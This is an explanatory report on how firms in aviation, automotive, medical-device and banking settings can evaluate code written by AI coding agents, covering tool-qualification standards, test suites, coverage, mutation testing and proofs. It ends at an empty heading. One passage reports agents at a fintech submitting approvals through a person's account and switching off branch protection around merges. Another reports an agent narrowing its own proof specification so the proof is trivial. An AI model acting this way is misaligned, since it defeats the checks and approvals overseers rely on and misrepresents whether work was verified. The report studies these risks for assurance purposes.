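# Evaluating AI-assisted software engineering in regulated settings: what test suites, red-teaming and audit logs can and cannot establish

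## What is being evaluated when an AI tool writes regulated software?

AI-assisted software engineering is the use of language models to write, test, review and submit code. In most industries, a firm can adopt the practice on its own judgement, but banks, medical-device makers, carmakers and aircraft suppliers must produce records showing regulators and outside auditors that their software is fit for use. A device maker, for example, works under the international standards ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) describes the firm's duty to keep its evidence consistent across requirements, design decisions, software changes, verification results, complaints and data from devices already on the market. The firm still has that duty when a model writes the code. But the model can also write the tests,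 draft the change description and submit the approval, so records that look the same as before may be weaker evidence that the software is fit for use.

### Assistants and agents

A coding assistant responds to a prompt. It completes a line, explains an old function or drafts a test, and a person decides what to do with the result. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read a repository (the store of a project's code and its history), edit files, run commands and submit changes. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the commands and records the results. eu-LISA, the EU agency for large-scale IT systems in security and justice, makes a similar distinction in *Generative AI in Software Development*, where an assistant handles a single prompt and an agent carries out multi-step tasks autonomously, with other software. Anthropic's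 Claude Code and Cognition's Devin are agents in this sense. GitHub Copilot began as an assistant and now also has an agent mode, so a product's name isn't enough to show which of the two a firm is using.

Deutsche Bank is among the more cautious banks. More than 15,000 of its developers have coding assistants, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*. Writing for the bank in *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking*, Reeves (2026) says that developers may never deploy AI-generated code without review, that they are accountable for every line, and that the bank is still preparing for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs was bringing in Devin to work alongside nearly 12,000 engineers. But by late 2026, after weighing productivity and risk, the bank had withdrawn Claude Code and GitHub's tools from most staff outside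 engineering, according to the Bloomberg story in NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account from inside a bank, Itaú Unibanco in Brazil. It follows one engineer who built a digital-signature platform in nine weeks of 2025, a job the bank had scoped for four people. The engineer divided the work by how much judgement it needed. For business rules and user-facing logic, Copilot wrote the code and the engineer checked each output against the specification. Devin worked alone on infrastructure, message queues and connections to other systems. The bank's release pipeline blocked every feature until tests exercised at least 90% of its code and all its integration tests (tests of several components working together) passed. In the final count, all 113 passed, which,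 Vilas Boas and colleagues write, "reflects the gate rather than a guarantee of correctness". Agents had also generated those tests from the specifications that guided the code, though the engineer reviewed and added to them. The only defect recorded after validation was an accessibility bug, found during manual sign-off. These results come from a single project that had no outside audit.

The medical-device case concerns the code files that engineers write so that a program can build a firm's cloud systems. Heinan Cabouly, who leads that work at an unnamed device company, used Claude Code on such files for three months. According to TechTarget's *IT orgs cautiously try AI agents for infrastructure as code*, he credits it with catching a bug that would probably have caused a production incident and a compliance finding. The agents also repeatedly used variables that did not exist, an error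 that standard validation tests would have missed. His engineers must now explain what every setting does in terms of the cloud provider's actual behaviour.

In 2025, Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had to implement a US tax law of more than 900 pages by a shipping deadline, before the official forms were available. VentureBeat reported that Intuit's developers used Claude to translate the law into the in-house language of the company's tax engine and to find which existing code the new provisions affected. They then built a test framework that identifies the code segment that caused each failure. Intuit has since announced that it will deploy Claude Code across its engineering organisation.

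Published evidence from regulated settings is still thin, and much of it is about speed. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a study by the fintech firm Zafin of its own production code, compares the time AI-assisted work took with human estimates for the same work. It also notes that few studies look at live regulated codebases. Time savings are useful to know, but regulators need to know whether the software does what it should.

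### A payment that must not be made twice

In this small, invented example, a bank customer pays 50 euros from her phone. The app sends the request and the payment service debits her account, but the reply is lost and the request times out. The app can't determine whether the payment went through, so it sends the request again. A coding agent has been asked to build this retry feature, and the bank's one firm requirement is that a retry must never cause a second charge.

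The usual remedy is for the app to generate a unique key when the customer presses "pay" and attach it to every attempt at that payment. The service stores each key it has handled, together with the result. If the key comes in again, the service returns the stored result and debits nothing. The service also has to record which user each key belongs to, because two customers' apps might produce the same one. In the faulty version, the agent has tied the key to the login session instead of the user.

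The two versions behave identically as long as the customer stays logged in. But suppose her session expires during the wait, she logs in again, and the app retries with the original key. The service looks for that key under the new session, finds nothing, and debits another 50 euros. This fault is easy to miss because a typical test logs in once at the start and stays logged in.

Two terms help explain what went wrong. A claim is a statement about the software, or about the tool that wrote it, that could turn out to be false. "The retry feature is safe" is too vague to check. A usable claim would be that, for any user and any key, the service debits the account at most once, however often the user logs in between attempts. Assurance evidence is a recorded result offered in support of a stated claim. A test that retries within a single session is decent evidence that such retries cause no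 second charge but weak evidence for the wider claim, and the test result itself does not show this difference.

Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. If the bank's specification had asked only for the service to recognise repeats within a session, the faulty code would have passed verification but failed validation, because the customer wants to pay once whatever happens to her login. Vilas Boas and colleagues found something similar at Itaú. When a specification left out the undocumented behaviour of an older system, the generated code violated that behaviour, and the repair cost more than a fuller specification would have.

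A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's output is correct. For the retry feature, a good oracle would check that the account shows exactly one debit of 50 euros. A poor one would check only that the second request returned a success status, which it does in both versions. A person can also be an oracle. Intuit uses language models to help evaluate AI-generated output, but VentureBeat reported that a human tax expert still has to judge whether the result is right.

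Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the evidence has been gathered, and that someone must accept. Even with the key tied to the user, the service might crash after debiting the account but before storing the key. If the bank has no convincing test for a crash at that point, someone with the authority must either accept prompt refunds as an adequate response or hold the release.

### The tool, the change and the agent's conduct

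Three different things can be under evaluation when the bank asks whether its retry feature is acceptable.

One thing being evaluated is the tool, meaning the model together with its harness and settings. The evaluation measures how often the tool errs across many tasks, and on what kinds of work. This error rate may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model. Some safety standards also require tool qualification, a formal demonstration that a firm can rely on a development tool for a stated use.

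Another thing being evaluated is the change, meaning a specific set of edits to a specific version of the code. Whether the key belongs to the user or to the session is a fact about the change, regardless of whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

Evaluation also covers the agent's conduct in producing and submitting that change, including the files it read, the commands it ran, any safeguards it switched off and any approvals it submitted. Conduct needs to be assessed separately because the finished code may show no trace of it.

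At Bashi AI, a London fintech startup, tests of the code could not show how agents had behaved in getting it accepted. The firm was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a service company's controls, including whether it authorises, tests, approves and implements changes in a controlled way. Its rule was that every change to the main code needed a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined the 263 changes that entered the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding automated dependency updates. All of them formally met the rule, but for 71 the only approval was submitted by an agent through the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, writes that he made the decision behind some approvals from his account and left others to the agent, with no record of which was which. The code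 in those 71 changes may be sound, but its test results cannot show who decided to accept it. Nor could they show that, in the days before the period he examined, agents had switched off branch protection (the setting that enforces the rule) around individual merges. This account covers one small firm and comes from the person whose account was involved, but the same uncertainty about who approved a change would exist wherever agents act through people's accounts and the platform records only the account.

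Bank supervisors have started asking about conduct too. A Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), cites unnamed sources in reporting that US regulators are asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and whether they can audit the agents' decisions. The inquiries centre on agents in areas such as cybersecurity, so it's less clear how closely supervisors look at agents that write code.

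Evidence about one of these objects, such as the tool, doesn't carry over to another, such as the change, without an argument. According to eu-LISA, the leading models in early 2026 resolved about 77% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems on GitHub. Even taken at face value, that figure doesn't show whether the bank's retry feature is correct.

A better argument would combine the tool's error rate with what the bank knows about its tests. Suppose an agent gets 200 out of 1,000 changes wrong, and the test suite passes all 800 correct changes and 60 of the wrong ones (these numbers are invented). Of the 860 changes that pass, about 7% are wrong. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the retry feature is wrong from 20% to about 7%, if two assumptions hold. The feature has to resemble the thousand changes behind the error rate, and the suite has to catch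 its likely faults about as often as it catches faults in general. The second assumption fails at the invented bank. If no test logs in twice, the suite passes every change with the session-key fault, so a pass does not make that fault less likely.

The other steps also need arguments. One correct retry feature is little evidence of how the agent will do on its next hundred tasks. An agent might stay within its permissions and leave a complete record of its commands, but still wrongly tie the key to the session. Or it might correctly tie the key to the user, but copy real customers' payment details into its test data, causing a data-protection incident for the bank.

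The usual kinds of evidence address these objects as follows. A dash means that the evidence does not address the object directly.

| Evidence | The tool | The change | The agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing test suite | – | Does this code behave as the tests expect? | – |
| Benchmark score | How often does the tool succeed on a standard set of tasks? | – | – |
| Failure-free runs | How often does the agent fail, if the runs are agent tasks? | How often does the software fail, if the runs are its own operation? | – |
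| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) | Can an attacker make the agent misbehave? | – | – |
| Audit log (a time-ordered record of events) | – | – | What did the agent do, and when? |
| Signed result, or attestation | – | Which exact version does the result belong to? | Which identity signed it? |
| Human review | – | Does a reader find fault with the code? | Does a reader find fault with the session record, if the reviewer opens it? |

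## When is checking the output enough, and when must the tool itself be qualified?

A firm that builds safety-related software with a tool has to allow for the tool's mistakes. The firm can check everything the tool produces as thoroughly as it would check a person's work, and then it needs no special trust in the tool. If it wants to skip some of that checking, it must first qualify the tool for that use.

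Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, illustrates the rule with a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. If engineers verify those instructions by hand, the firm can relax or drop the compiler's qualification requirements. A tool that checks code against coding rules needs more qualification if the firm uses its clean reports to justify cutting tests. The European railway standard EN 50128, which Bagnara quotes, similarly lets a firm support a tool's output with the same process steps it would apply to manual work. Bagnara, a professor, is also chief technology officer of a firm that makes a rule checker, so he has a commercial interest in qualification. However, regulators describe the rule in much the same way.

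The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has now applied this principle to AI. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Without such verification, a firm that relies on an output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is close to a regulator's position on coding agents, but the paper isn't binding, and it covers AI-based tools in general without mentioning generated code.

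### Aircraft software

Aircraft suppliers mostly work to DO-178C, a standard for developing and verifying onboard software. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), EASA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to comply with the airworthiness rules. The standard assigns software a level according to the possible effects of its failure. A failure could be catastrophic at level A, would have minor effects at level D, and would have no effect on safety at level E.

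Section 12.2 of DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification. It does if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the output in the way the standard prescribes. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) has a shorter version, in which firms must qualify a tool when they rely on its output without full manual verification. The firm then works out which of three criteria describes its use of the tool:

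- Under criterion 1, the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Under criterion 2, the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the firm also uses the result to justify cutting some other verification or development work.
- Under criterion 3, the tool could miss an error, but the firm doesn't use the result to cut any other work.

A program that searches code for arithmetic overflows, where a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it, falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces an engineer's manual search. Criterion 2 applies if the firm also leaves out the code that would handle an overflow in flight because the program found none.

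The software level and the criterion together select one of five tool qualification levels. TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and the firm cuts other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
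| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work required at each level. At TQL-5, the firm can treat the tool as a black box, writing down what it needs the tool to do and showing that the tool does it in the firm's own environment. The higher levels also require evidence about how the supplier built the tool, and at TQL-1 this requirement is roughly as demanding as the one for level A flight software. A firm that uses a language model over the internet is unlikely to have any such evidence.

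Suppose a coding agent writes a function for level A flight-control software. If engineers review the code against its requirements, test it and measure how much of its structure the tests exercise, all as DO-178C prescribes, the agent needs no qualification. Its code gets the same treatment as code from a new contractor. If the firm accepts the code without that verification, criterion 1 applies and the agent must be qualified to TQL-1. For level C software, it would need TQL-3.

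The firm can also lose the exemption without noticing. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, and nobody verifies the tests, the firm is relying on the agent as a verification tool. That use falls under criterion 3, or criterion 2 if the firm cuts other checks because the agent's tests passed. The code would also lack the independent verification that exempted the agent, because the same misreading of a requirement could affect both the code and its tests.

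### Cars

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, covers tools in part 8, clause 11. The firm first records which tool it will use, the tool's configuration and environment, the task, and the safety level of the software being developed. These levels, called ASILs, run from A to D, with D the strictest. The firm then makes two judgements.

A tool's impact class depends on whether a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related software or cause the tool to miss one. The tool is in class TI2 if either is possible and TI1 if not. The standard has only these two classes, although some web pages also list a TI3.

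Tool error detection is about the firm's confidence that something in its process would prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 for low or unknown confidence. The two judgements give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool confidence level (TCL) is the confidence that the firm needs to have in the tool, so TCL3 is the most demanding result, and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For a TCL3 tool on ASIL C or D software, Bagnara reports that the standard recommends validating the tool and developing it under a safety standard more strongly than it recommends evaluating the supplier's development process or using confidence from past use. A carmaker therefore couldn't rely much on its engineers having used an agent for a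 year without trouble.

A coding agent is always TI2, because it can introduce errors. If all of its output is independently verified, the firm can argue for TD1, which gives TCL1 and means the tool needs no qualification. Without that verification, the agent is TD3 and therefore TCL3.

A firm arguing for TD1 has to show that its checks are good at catching the errors this tool makes, not just that it checks everything. The invented bank's test suite, for example, could not support this argument for the session-key fault, because no test logs in twice.

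The automotive coding assistant in *Generation and Verification* (2026) raises the same problem. Its evaluators used 822 held-out functions to compare generated code with human-written production code that predated the assistant. They scored the code against coding rules with simple pattern-matching checkers, and concluded that production use requires established automotive linters (programs that check code against such rules). Even a good linter would mainly support the claim that the code follows the rules, so a carmaker arguing for TD1 would also need checks of what the code does.

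A supplier's certificate can't replace this analysis. Bagnara argues that a firm can qualify a tool only in the specific context of its use, and that the user has the final responsibility. A supplier can provide test suites and documents, and he estimates that good ones cut the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. His firm operates in this market, which is a reason to treat the estimate with some caution.

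IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has three tool classes: T1 tools produce nothing that can end up in the running program, T2 tools can miss a defect but can't create one, and T3 tools produce output that contributes to the program. A coding agent that writes code is T3. IEC 62304, for medical-device software, has no comparable classes, though firms following it are expected to plan and control the tools that could affect the software.

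### Medical-device production

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (3 February 2026) covers software that a firm uses to make medical devices or run its quality system, but not software in the devices themselves. If an agent writes the program that controls the temperature at which a factory seals insulin pumps, the guidance applies. If the agent writes the pump's dosing code, FDA refers the firm to its older guidance on software validation instead. Firms don't have to follow the recommendations in the 2026 guidance, but they must validate production software for its intended use.

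The firm first identifies the intended use of each feature, then considers which failures are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely (FDA's example is a power cut). A feature has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The firm matches its checks on such a feature to the possible harm to a patient, and its checks on other features to the possible disruption of production or of the quality system.

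A pair of examples in the guidance closely resembles the rule in aviation and cars. In both, a planning system automatically orders and delivers manufacturing materials. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate when a qualified person checks the materials before use, because a mix-up shouldn't reach the product. If the system also does the checking, the same ordering feature has high process risk.

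FDA includes AI and machine-learning tools in this framework when a firm uses them in production or the quality system. It also includes development tools that test production software or automate its testing. Firms must validate these tools too, but FDA classes them as supporting software, which often carries lower risk. For some of them, the supplier's validation records and a correct installation may be enough.

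An agent that writes tests probably doesn't belong in this lower-risk group. FDA's example is a tool that turns an engineer's actions on a screen into test scripts. The manufacturer rates the risk as low because the tool runs in a separate test environment and its failure would only delay updates. An agent could fail in a worse way, by writing a test that passes when it should fail and so lets a fault reach the production line. That failure is reasonably foreseeable, so a firm would have trouble justifying a low rating unless something else would catch the fault.

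FDA also gives the example of a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer step through code to find errors. Quality-system obligations don't apply to it, and developers remove all debugger content before the software goes into use. An agent that writes production code is different because its output stays in the software. The firm has to validate the finished software in any case.

The guidance repeats FDA's earlier position that testing software is often not enough on its own to show that it is fit for its intended use. FDA wants firms to prevent defects, and also lets them rely on other controls, such as later inspections, continuous monitoring and assessment of the supplier's development practices.

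For the record, FDA recommends that the firm write down:

- the intended use and the result of the risk analysis
- what it tested and what problems it found
- a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, including how it resolved those problems
- who did the testing and when, with a review and approval where appropriate

FDA prefers digital records, such as system logs and audit trails, to screenshots and paper copies. Its sample record is for a spreadsheet and gives the exact version tested. Even the version could be hard to record for an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, if the supplier changes the model without changing its name.

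### Banks

Banking rules have no scheme like DO-330 for development tools. The nearest candidates are the rules on model risk and on operational resilience.

Model-risk rules developed around credit scoring and the pricing of financial products. SR 11-7, the US supervisors' 2011 guidance, defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A coding agent turns a request into code, so on a literal reading it falls outside that definition. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, in effect since May 2024, also cover models with qualitative outputs, which gives a bank more reason to treat an agent as a model. Under either definition, a credit-scoring model is still a model even if an agent wrote its code.

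The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, affects the agent's work more directly because it requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems in a controlled way. For an EU bank, this covers the retry feature regardless of who or what wrote it. The Act also regulates firms' dependence on outside technology suppliers, so a contract for a hosted coding agent may well fall under it. But a bank can meet these duties without qualifying the agent as a tool. In practice, it has to rely on checking the change and controlling its release.

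### Can a firm qualify a language model?

Validating a tool means testing it against its functional specification, in the user's own environment and the exact configuration they will run. An international standard defines the C language, and Bagnara writes that a proper test suite for a C compiler needs tens of thousands of tests. A coding agent has no complete specification of this kind. Whether a retry feature it writes is correct depends on the request, the existing code and perhaps some undocumented behaviour of the old system.

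One response is to limit what the model does. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) presents work at the chipmaker NVIDIA in which AI reviewers check material that other AI tools generate. The paper calls the reviewers deterministic and one such tool "ISO 26262-classified". Classification is useful, but it only establishes how much confidence the firm needs in the tool. If the result is TCL2 or TCL3, the firm still has to establish that confidence through validation or another qualification method.

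A narrow job is much easier to specify and test than general coding. Suppose an AI reviewer must flag every requirement that lacks a measurable limit. The firm plants 300 such defects in old documents, and the reviewer misses 9 of them, or 3% (these numbers are invented). If engineers still read every requirement, the reviewer is an extra check and a few misses do little harm. If the engineers stop reading them, about 3 in 100 defects of this type would get through, assuming the planted defects resemble real ones. Whether 3% is acceptable then depends on what later checks would catch.

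Variable output is another obstacle to qualification. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) notes that AI results are probabilistic and don't really fit the predictability that qualification processes expect. The slides are from a London workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. They also question whether firms can estimate a tool's false positives and false negatives, or explain how it reached a decision.

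Engineers can reduce the variation by fixing the model, its settings and the machine it runs on until the same input gives the same output, which helps an auditor repeat a result. But a repeatable agent could still make the same mistake every time, such as tying the payment key to the session. A harder problem is that a small change in the wording of a request can lead the model to write different code. A compiler applies the same translation rules to every program, so the firm can infer a good deal from tests of the compiler about programs it hasn't tested. The firm has weaker grounds for extending an agent's results to untested requests.

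Bagnara shows a short C function for which one test exercises all the source code but, with compiler optimisation switched on, leaves some of the compiled instructions unexecuted. He also warns that changing a single compiler option can lead a checking tool to analyse the wrong code. An agent's configuration is much larger than a compiler's. It includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the contents of the repository, which change with every accepted edit.

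Under EASA's 2017 guidance, a firm should analyse the impact of any change to a qualified tool or its environment. For a conventional tool, the supplier can list the functions it altered, and the firm can argue for retesting only those. Retraining a language model may affect any part of its behaviour, so no such list exists. I think it would be safest to assume that a retrained model needs full requalification.

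A firm can avoid most of this by freezing the tool. It runs a copy of an openly available model on its own machines and decides when to change anything. The aircraft industry is used to working this way, and EASA's guidance still lets firms use some tools they qualified under DO-178B, the standard's 1992 edition. However, a firm that freezes its tool goes without later improvements, and the model's known weaknesses remain.

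### Verify everything, narrow the use or change the standards

Existing rules already allow firms to treat the model as an unqualified author and verify all its work. The standards have never required anyone to qualify a human programmer, and they deal with human error by requiring checks of the work. ELISA's slides similarly conclude that firms need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. EASA is stricter. It warns that a human in the loop is not enough and grants its exemption only with full, independent verification.

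This approach saves the firm time on writing code but little on verifying it, and verification is often the larger part of the work on critical software. It also makes the firm depend more on its checking tools. A linter can miss an error, which puts it in class TI2, so a carmaker that relies on one has to classify it and perhaps qualify it. That is still easier than qualifying the agent, because a linter has defined rules to test against.

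Qualifying a narrow, frozen use is more plausible for reviewing code than for writing it. A firm can add an AI reviewer to its existing checks without qualifying it under DO-178C, as long as the reviewer doesn't replace any required work. The firm can then record what the reviewer catches and misses before it considers removing a human check. But narrowing the job makes the agent less useful, and a job as open-ended as "implement whatever the next ticket asks for" can't be specified tightly enough to validate.

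Others want to change the standards, and some of that work is under way. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard due at the end of 2026, ED-324/ARP6983, which mainly covers AI inside aviation products. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes "Trustworthy AI tools" in the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027. There is also a precedent for accepting other routes from 2021, when a task force led by EASA and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, produced twenty criteria for judging alternatives to DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware.

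New standards could specify what kind of evidence counts, such as a measured error rate for a defined task. That would help because the present schemes suit tools with a fixed function, but firms would still have to produce the evidence. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* proposes a chain of AI tools for all the software work under ISO 26262, with very few human interventions, but describes the concept as primarily theoretical.

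For code that goes into an aircraft or a car, full verification is therefore the only one of these options a firm can readily defend today. Its success depends above all on the quality of the checks.

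## What does a passing test suite show about a change?

A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. A passing suite shows that the outputs matched the expected results for the inputs tested, in the environment where the tests ran. Any wider claim, such as that a retry never causes a second charge, needs a reason to believe that these tests would have failed if the claim were false.

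A test suite usually covers only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Payments between one cent and 10,000 euros already allow a million different amounts, and the account, the key, the delay and the number of logins can vary too. Testers also pick inputs they think matter instead of drawing them at random, so a hundred passes don't provide an estimate of the failure rate. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair code which built a system command from outside input. The agent added a length check but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because all their inputs were harmless. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, but a stronger model's patch with the same flaw would also pass such tests.

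The test environment can hide a fault too. If the invented bank tests on one server and runs the live service on several, two attempts at the same payment could reach different servers at the same moment. Each server might then find the key unused and debit the account.

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding which output is correct for a given input. The answer can come from a written specification, an expert, an older version of the program, a general rule such as "it must not crash", or another model. *DualGauge*, a benchmark described in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), uses a language model to score each test result as pass, fail or unknown. An oracle can be too lenient, like the success-status check for the retry feature, or too strict. A false oracle is a test that rejects correct behaviour because it is based on a misreading of the specification.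 Tests written alongside a particular fix are prone to a similar problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that they check that fix and may reject other valid solutions.

### Coverage

Coverage tools record which parts of the code run during the tests. Suppose a single check in the payment service allows a debit only if the key is new and the balance covers the payment.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. A single test, with a new key and enough money, runs every statement here. Branch coverage requires each decision to come out both ways, so it needs a second test in which the service doesn't debit, such as one with a repeated key and enough money. But both tests would pass even if the agent had left out the balance check.

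Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay the same. Three tests are enough:

| Test | Is the key new? | Does the balance cover the payment? | Does the service debit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |

Tests A and B differ only in the key, and A and C only in the balance. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) does not require a test that combines a repeated key with too little money. A decision with *n* independent conditions can need as few as *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions might take 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination. DO-178C requires statement coverage for level C software, adding decision coverage at level B and MC/DC at level A.

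Suppose the service has the session-key fault, so that "new" means "new in this login session". If each test logs in once, all three pass with full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage. The correct and faulty versions contain the same decision and differ only in where the service looks up the key. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can reveal code that never ran but not a case the code fails to distinguish. DO-178C partly deals with this by having engineers derive their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to look for gaps. A tester who started from "however often the user logs in" would probably write a test with two logins.

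Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. A test that calls the service and ignores the result adds as much coverage as one that counts the debits. The 90% gate at Itaú therefore limited how much code the tests could leave unrun, but it set no standard for how carefully they checked the rest.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would detect a fault. A tool copies the program and makes one small change to the copy, such as replacing "and" with "or" or deleting a line. It then runs the suite on this altered copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the mutant is said to be "killed", and if all the tests pass, it has "survived". The tool repeats this for many mutants.

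Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. Suppose a loop counts attempts one at a time and stops when the count equals three. Changing "equals three" to "is at least three" makes no difference. An engineer often has to identify equivalent mutants by hand. In an invented example, a suite kills 96 of 120 mutants, and 4 of the survivors are equivalent. Excluding those 4, the mutation score is 96 out of 116, or about 83%.

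Surviving mutants are often more useful than the mutation score. In the payment check, a tool might change "the balance is at least the payment" to "the balance is more than the payment". The three MC/DC tests kill this mutant only if the balance in test A equals the payment. On the faulty service, a mutant that looked up keys by user instead of session would also survive, because tests with one login can't distinguish the two. An engineer who noticed this mutant would see that the suite doesn't check whether keys belong to a user or a session. But not every tool generates that kind of mutant, so a suite could score well and still have this gap.

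*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) examined kill rates for tests that Claude wrote in open-source projects including Quay and AWX, and found the tests no weaker than human-written ones. The commits almost always contained both a feature and its tests. A high kill rate for such tests shows that they check the new code's behavior closely, but it can't rule out that the code and tests are based on the same misreading of the requirements.

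### Property-based and differential testing

An ordinary test checks one input against its expected answer, while a property-based test checks a rule against many inputs that a tool generates to try to break it. For the retry feature, the rule is that any sequence of logins, timeouts and attempts with one user's key produces at most one debit. A pass is evidence that the rule holds across all the generated sequences, and nobody has to write an expected answer for each one.

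Suppose 5% of the sequences include a new login between two attempts that reach the service. If the tool draws 100 sequences independently, the chance that none of them exposes the session-key fault is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. But if the generator never logs the user out, no number of sequences will expose the fault.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. When the programs are the old and new versions of the same code, this adds evidence that they behave alike, which is useful when nobody has a complete specification. *DeepDiff* (2026) applies differential testing to security patches. It treats the original program's behaviour as correct for every input that the program handles without crashing, so a patch should change the behaviour only on the input that triggers the crash. In a case from OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools,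 existing validation accepted a patch that stopped the crash but introduced two other defects. Comparing the patched program with the original exposed the difference in behaviour.

The old version is a poor standard for judging behavior that was already wrong or is supposed to change. The bank could compare its old and new services on ordinary payments, but not on retry protection, which the old service lacks.

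Even when a change can be compared with another implementation, someone has to judge the differences. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests that separate an AI tool's patch from the human-written reference patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) later reviewed the results for 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' available tests exposed 68 incorrect patches. PatchDiff found suspicious differences in 260, of which 215 had also passed the broader tests. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. The reference patch sometimes included behaviour that the original request hadn't asked for.

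### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input that satisfies a stated condition, including inputs nobody thought to test. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, write the usual goal as:

∀ *s*, *t*: φ(*s*) ∧ ⟨*P*, *s*⟩ →* ⟨done, *t*⟩ ⟹ ψ(*s*, *t*)

Here φ is the condition on the starting state *s*, *P* is the program, and ψ is the required relation between *s* and the final state *t*. The formula means that whenever the program starts in a permitted state and finishes, the specification allows the result. It doesn't guarantee that the program will finish, which requires a separate proof.

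For the payment service, the requirement ψ could be at most one debit per user and key. No valid proof exists for the faulty version if the condition φ allows any number of logins. But if φ implicitly covers only a single session, the proof succeeds even though the customer can still pay twice. The proof removes the doubt about untested inputs that meet the condition, but someone must check that the condition and the requirement are the right ones.

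An agent can make this mistake when it writes its own specification. In one of Zhai and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to prove a property of a loop that adds up numbers. In two of the runs, it restricted the proof to inputs of zero or less, which excluded every case in which the loop adds anything. In another case, a specification for splitting text into words included only 4 of the 29 whitespace characters that Python recognises.

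Zhai and colleagues also assembled 24 packages of programs, specifications and proofs, 12 of which had a deliberate defect. The proofs in all 24 passed checking. One defective package contained an added rule that skipped the incorrect program and asserted the desired result. An AI auditor identified all 12 defective packages and accepted all 12 sound ones. This is encouraging, but with only 12 packages in each group, the 95% confidence interval for each rate starts at 75.8%. The researchers who assembled the packages also developed the auditing method.

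The proof also relies on a model of the programming language. An early version of the researchers' model gave the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, where Python gives −2. The proof also assumes that the checking software is correct and that the program was translated correctly into the form the checker reads. A proof about the payment code could assume that the database stores a key and a debit together, so it wouldn't cover a crash after one is stored but before the other.

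### AI-written patches that pass their tests

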